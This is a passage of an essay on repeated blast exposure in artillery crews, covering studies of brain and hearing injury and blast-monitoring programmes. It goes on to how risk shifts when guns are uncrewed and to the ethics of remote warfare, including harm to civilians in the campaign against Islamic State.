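In larger studies, too, people in jobs with high blast exposure have more of certain injuries. Gildehaus, Skellington and colleagues (2026), in *Health Outcomes of U.S. Active Component Service Members*, compared the records of 831,050 people who had held such jobs with those of 2.2 million who hadn't. After adjusting for age, sex, rank, deployment and other differences, they found 43 percent more first diagnoses of brain injury and 39 percent more hearing injuries from noise in the high-blast group. Insomnia was about equally common in both groups, while migraine, high blood pressure, and depression or anxiety were slightly less common in the high-blast group.

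Most of the high-blast group were not artillery soldiers. The most common combat jobs in the group were infantry and air-base security, and infantry soldiers injure their heads in many ways unrelated to howitzers. Gildehaus and colleagues had no measurements of individual exposure, so somebody who spent two years in a high-blast job and ten at a desk still counted as highly exposed. This tends to hide a real effect, although more frequent medical checks in the high-blast jobs would exaggerate it.

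The rate of first diagnoses of these brain injuries was 30 percent higher after ten years than in the first year in the high-blast jobs, and 42 percent higher in the others. The researchers hadn't expected this. If most of the injuries came from blast exposure adding up over the years, the rate should have risen more in the high-blast jobs. Soldiers who felt ill may have left the service or changed jobs, or many may have already received their first diagnosis and so dropped out of the count. Migraine did fit the theory of accumulating harm, rising by 83 percent in the high-blast jobs and 61 percent in the rest.

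A smaller study of jobs closer to the guns, *Association of MOS-Based Blast Exposure With Medical Outcomes* (Carr, Kelley and colleagues, 2020), matched 50,254 soldiers in five high-blast jobs, including cannon crews, with the same number in other jobs that also involved deployment to war zones. The clearest difference was in tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears. High-blast soldiers were 19 to 31 percent more likely to see a doctor for it, depending on the stage of their careers. Neurological differences were smaller and were associated with single, stronger blasts. The evidence of hearing damage is therefore firmer than the evidence of lasting brain damage.

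Much of the detailed brain research concerns weapons other than artillery. Philipps describes tests of soldiers who had fired shoulder-launched rockets. The soldiers' memory, reactions and coordination were worse afterward but seemed to recover within days or weeks. *Integrated Blood Biomarker and Neurobehavioural Signatures of Latent Neuroinjury*, a Canadian study from January 2026, looked at soldiers who blow open walls and doors. It found signs of mild, lasting injury, but these came mostly from symptoms the soldiers reported, and tests of working memory added little. A howitzer's blast differs in strength and duration from those of rockets and breaching charges, so these results give a reason to study gun crews but don't show how badly a howitzer affects them.

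Heslop, Fortington and Gardner (2026) reviewed the field for Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs in *Neurocognitive Effects of Repetitive Low-Level Blast (rLLB) Overpressure Exposure in Humans*. They conclude that repeated low-level blast is associated with brain symptoms and could plausibly cause them, since animals exposed to it develop damaged nerve fibres and inflammation, but they don't consider the cause proven in people. They rate the certainty of the evidence as "very low to low", partly because post-traumatic stress, poor sleep, chronic pain and earlier head injuries produce the same symptoms and often affect how people fare more strongly. No test can yet separate the effects of blast from those of these conditions.

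Heslop and colleagues also found no established safe limit. The Pentagon's 4 psi threshold is a working rule, and staying below it may not keep a crew safe over 10,000 rounds. The researchers still see a case for avoiding unnecessary exposure while research continues. That is a good argument for moving artillery crews back, which has few drawbacks during training and makes sense even before the medical dispute is settled.

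### Counting blasts from now on

To settle the question, researchers need to measure each soldier's exposure and test the same people before and after it. The US military has begun the testing. According to GAO, 119,479 people in high-risk jobs, 86 percent of those eligible, took a computer test of attention, memory and thinking speed in the 2025 fiscal year. The Pentagon intends to repeat the test every five years, which is a long gap for an artillery crew. Alpha Battery did all its firing in two months, and a doctor could not tell from a test three years later when a decline began.

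Recording exposure has gone less well. GAO reports a shortage of the specialists who are supposed to document which weapons each person has used and how much blast they received. It recommended that the Pentagon work out what staff and equipment it needs, and the Pentagon agreed. Without those records, a veteran with memory problems may again have no proof that he was near a gun.

The Australian Army started a more detailed project in February 2026. According to the Department of Veterans' Affairs' *Study to gauge effects of blast exposure*, 101 soldiers from two infantry and two artillery organisations have joined so far, and the Army expects 400 by the end of 2027. Sensors on their helmets and body armour record each blast, and researchers compare the readings with symptoms, blood samples and regular cognitive tests. The results may lead to lower limits on rounds fired in training or to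 rest periods between exposures. They will be most useful for artillery if the researchers report gunners' results separately from those of infantry soldiers, who fire shoulder-launched weapons.

In June 2025 the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research in the United States began work on dose-response curves, which relate the amount of blast exposure to its effects on health. *WRAIR creates dose-response curve to predict the effects of blast overpressure* (Gonzalez, 2025) explains that trainers could use such curves to teach the same skills with less exposure. A reliable curve would also let an army calculate how far back a gun crew has to stand.

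### Where the risk goes

Ammunition handlers, drivers and repair crews still have to visit a gun that has no crew, and the enemy may already have found its position. An army that counts only gun-crew casualties will therefore overestimate the benefit of removing the crews. A gun that fires faster needs these visits more often.

Drone teams now face some of the danger that observers used to face, because the enemy hunts them too. A control vehicle may be far from the launcher, but the enemy can find it by detecting the radio signals it must send to command the launcher.

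An invented example shows how much this can matter. The figures are deaths per 10,000 days of operating one gun, calculated by multiplying the number of people in each job by each person's daily risk of death.

| Job | Crewed gun | Uncrewed gun |
|---|---|---|
| Gun crew | 5 people × 4 = 20 | 0 |
| Control vehicle | None | 2 people × 2 = 4 |
| Ammunition and driving | 2 people × 3 = 6 | 3 people × 4 = 12 |
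| Repair | 1 person × 2 = 2 | 2 people × 3 = 6 |
| Total | 28 | 22 |

The gun crew's risk disappears, but total deaths fall by only about a fifth. If one control vehicle ran four guns, its share of the deaths per gun would drop from 4 to 1, and total deaths would be about a third lower than with crewed guns. Using robotic vehicles to carry ammunition, as the US Army did with DeepFires, would also lower the figure for driving, though people would still have to load those vehicles.

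Risk can shift from an army to its partners. The United States relied on air strikes and artillery against Islamic State to keep its own infantry out of the fighting. Task & Purpose's *US artillery troops “plagued by nightmares,” other psychological troubles after fighting ISIS* notes that Kurdish-led and Arab fighters in Syria, and Iraqi soldiers and police, did most of the ground fighting. Hardly any Americans died in combat, but the campaign was much more dangerous for these partners.

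### Is it right to fight from a distance?

The moral argument for removing crews starts from what a state owes its soldiers. A state may order them to risk their lives only for a good reason, so if it can achieve the same legitimate aim with less danger to them and no more danger to anyone else, it should. A commander who kept five soldiers beside a howitzer that worked equally well without them would be risking their lives without a good reason.

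Critics reply that remote weapons do put others in more danger, partly because governments may use force more readily if few of their own soldiers are likely to die. The campaign against Islamic State gives this some support. According to Philipps, American planners knew that the public was tired of long wars in the Middle East, and chose a strategy that needed very few troops on the ground. But one campaign can't show what the government would have done without that option. It might have stayed out, relied on aircraft alone, or sent an army, with many more deaths on every side.

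Supporters of remote weapons can answer that it is wrong to keep soldiers in danger to restrain politicians, and that laws and votes in parliament can restrain a government without anybody dying. But these controls need public attention, which casualties tend to attract. The firing in Syria was largely secret, and few people outside the batteries knew how much there was.

The worry that uncrewed weapons make it easier to go to war also applies less to howitzers than to weapons that replace infantry. Gun crews already fight from kilometres away. In Iraq and Syria, American crews were mostly well back from the front, although some attacks on their bases killed people. Moving them further from the gun would probably have changed few decisions in Washington. Removing crews would matter more if a government sent uncrewed launchers somewhere it would never have sent soldiers.

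The other worry is about civilians. Crew members told Philipps that the secret task force directing their fire sometimes had them shell Raqqa in a grid pattern, with no specific target, to keep the enemy on edge. He also reports that the task force often bent the rules to hit mosques, schools, dams and power plants. US Central Command, which oversaw the task force, did not respond to his questions. The guns had full crews, but this did not protect the people of Raqqa, and whoever chose the targets was already out of danger.

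Air strikes offer similar evidence. The New York Times found that an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten members of one family, although officials had said it destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. The newspaper also reported that a secret strike cell in the war against Islamic State often sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians, according to people who worked with it. Both cases concern how people identified and approved targets, and neither shows that a pilot in the air would have made a better decision.

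Distance could make people more careful. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 fired within a minute because it believed a missile was coming at it, and operators who are safe don't have that reason to hurry. This is a good argument for keeping the people who choose targets out of danger. It applies less to a howitzer crew, which seldom sees the target or decides whether to fire.

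A remote crew can still endanger civilians by hiding near them. A control vehicle that needs cover from drones is safer in a barn or under a block of flats than in a field, but people living there may die when the enemy finds it. The laws of war require armies to keep military targets away from densely populated areas as far as feasible. An army that moves its soldiers from the gun to a village protects them partly by endangering the villagers, which the moral argument for removing crews does not justify.
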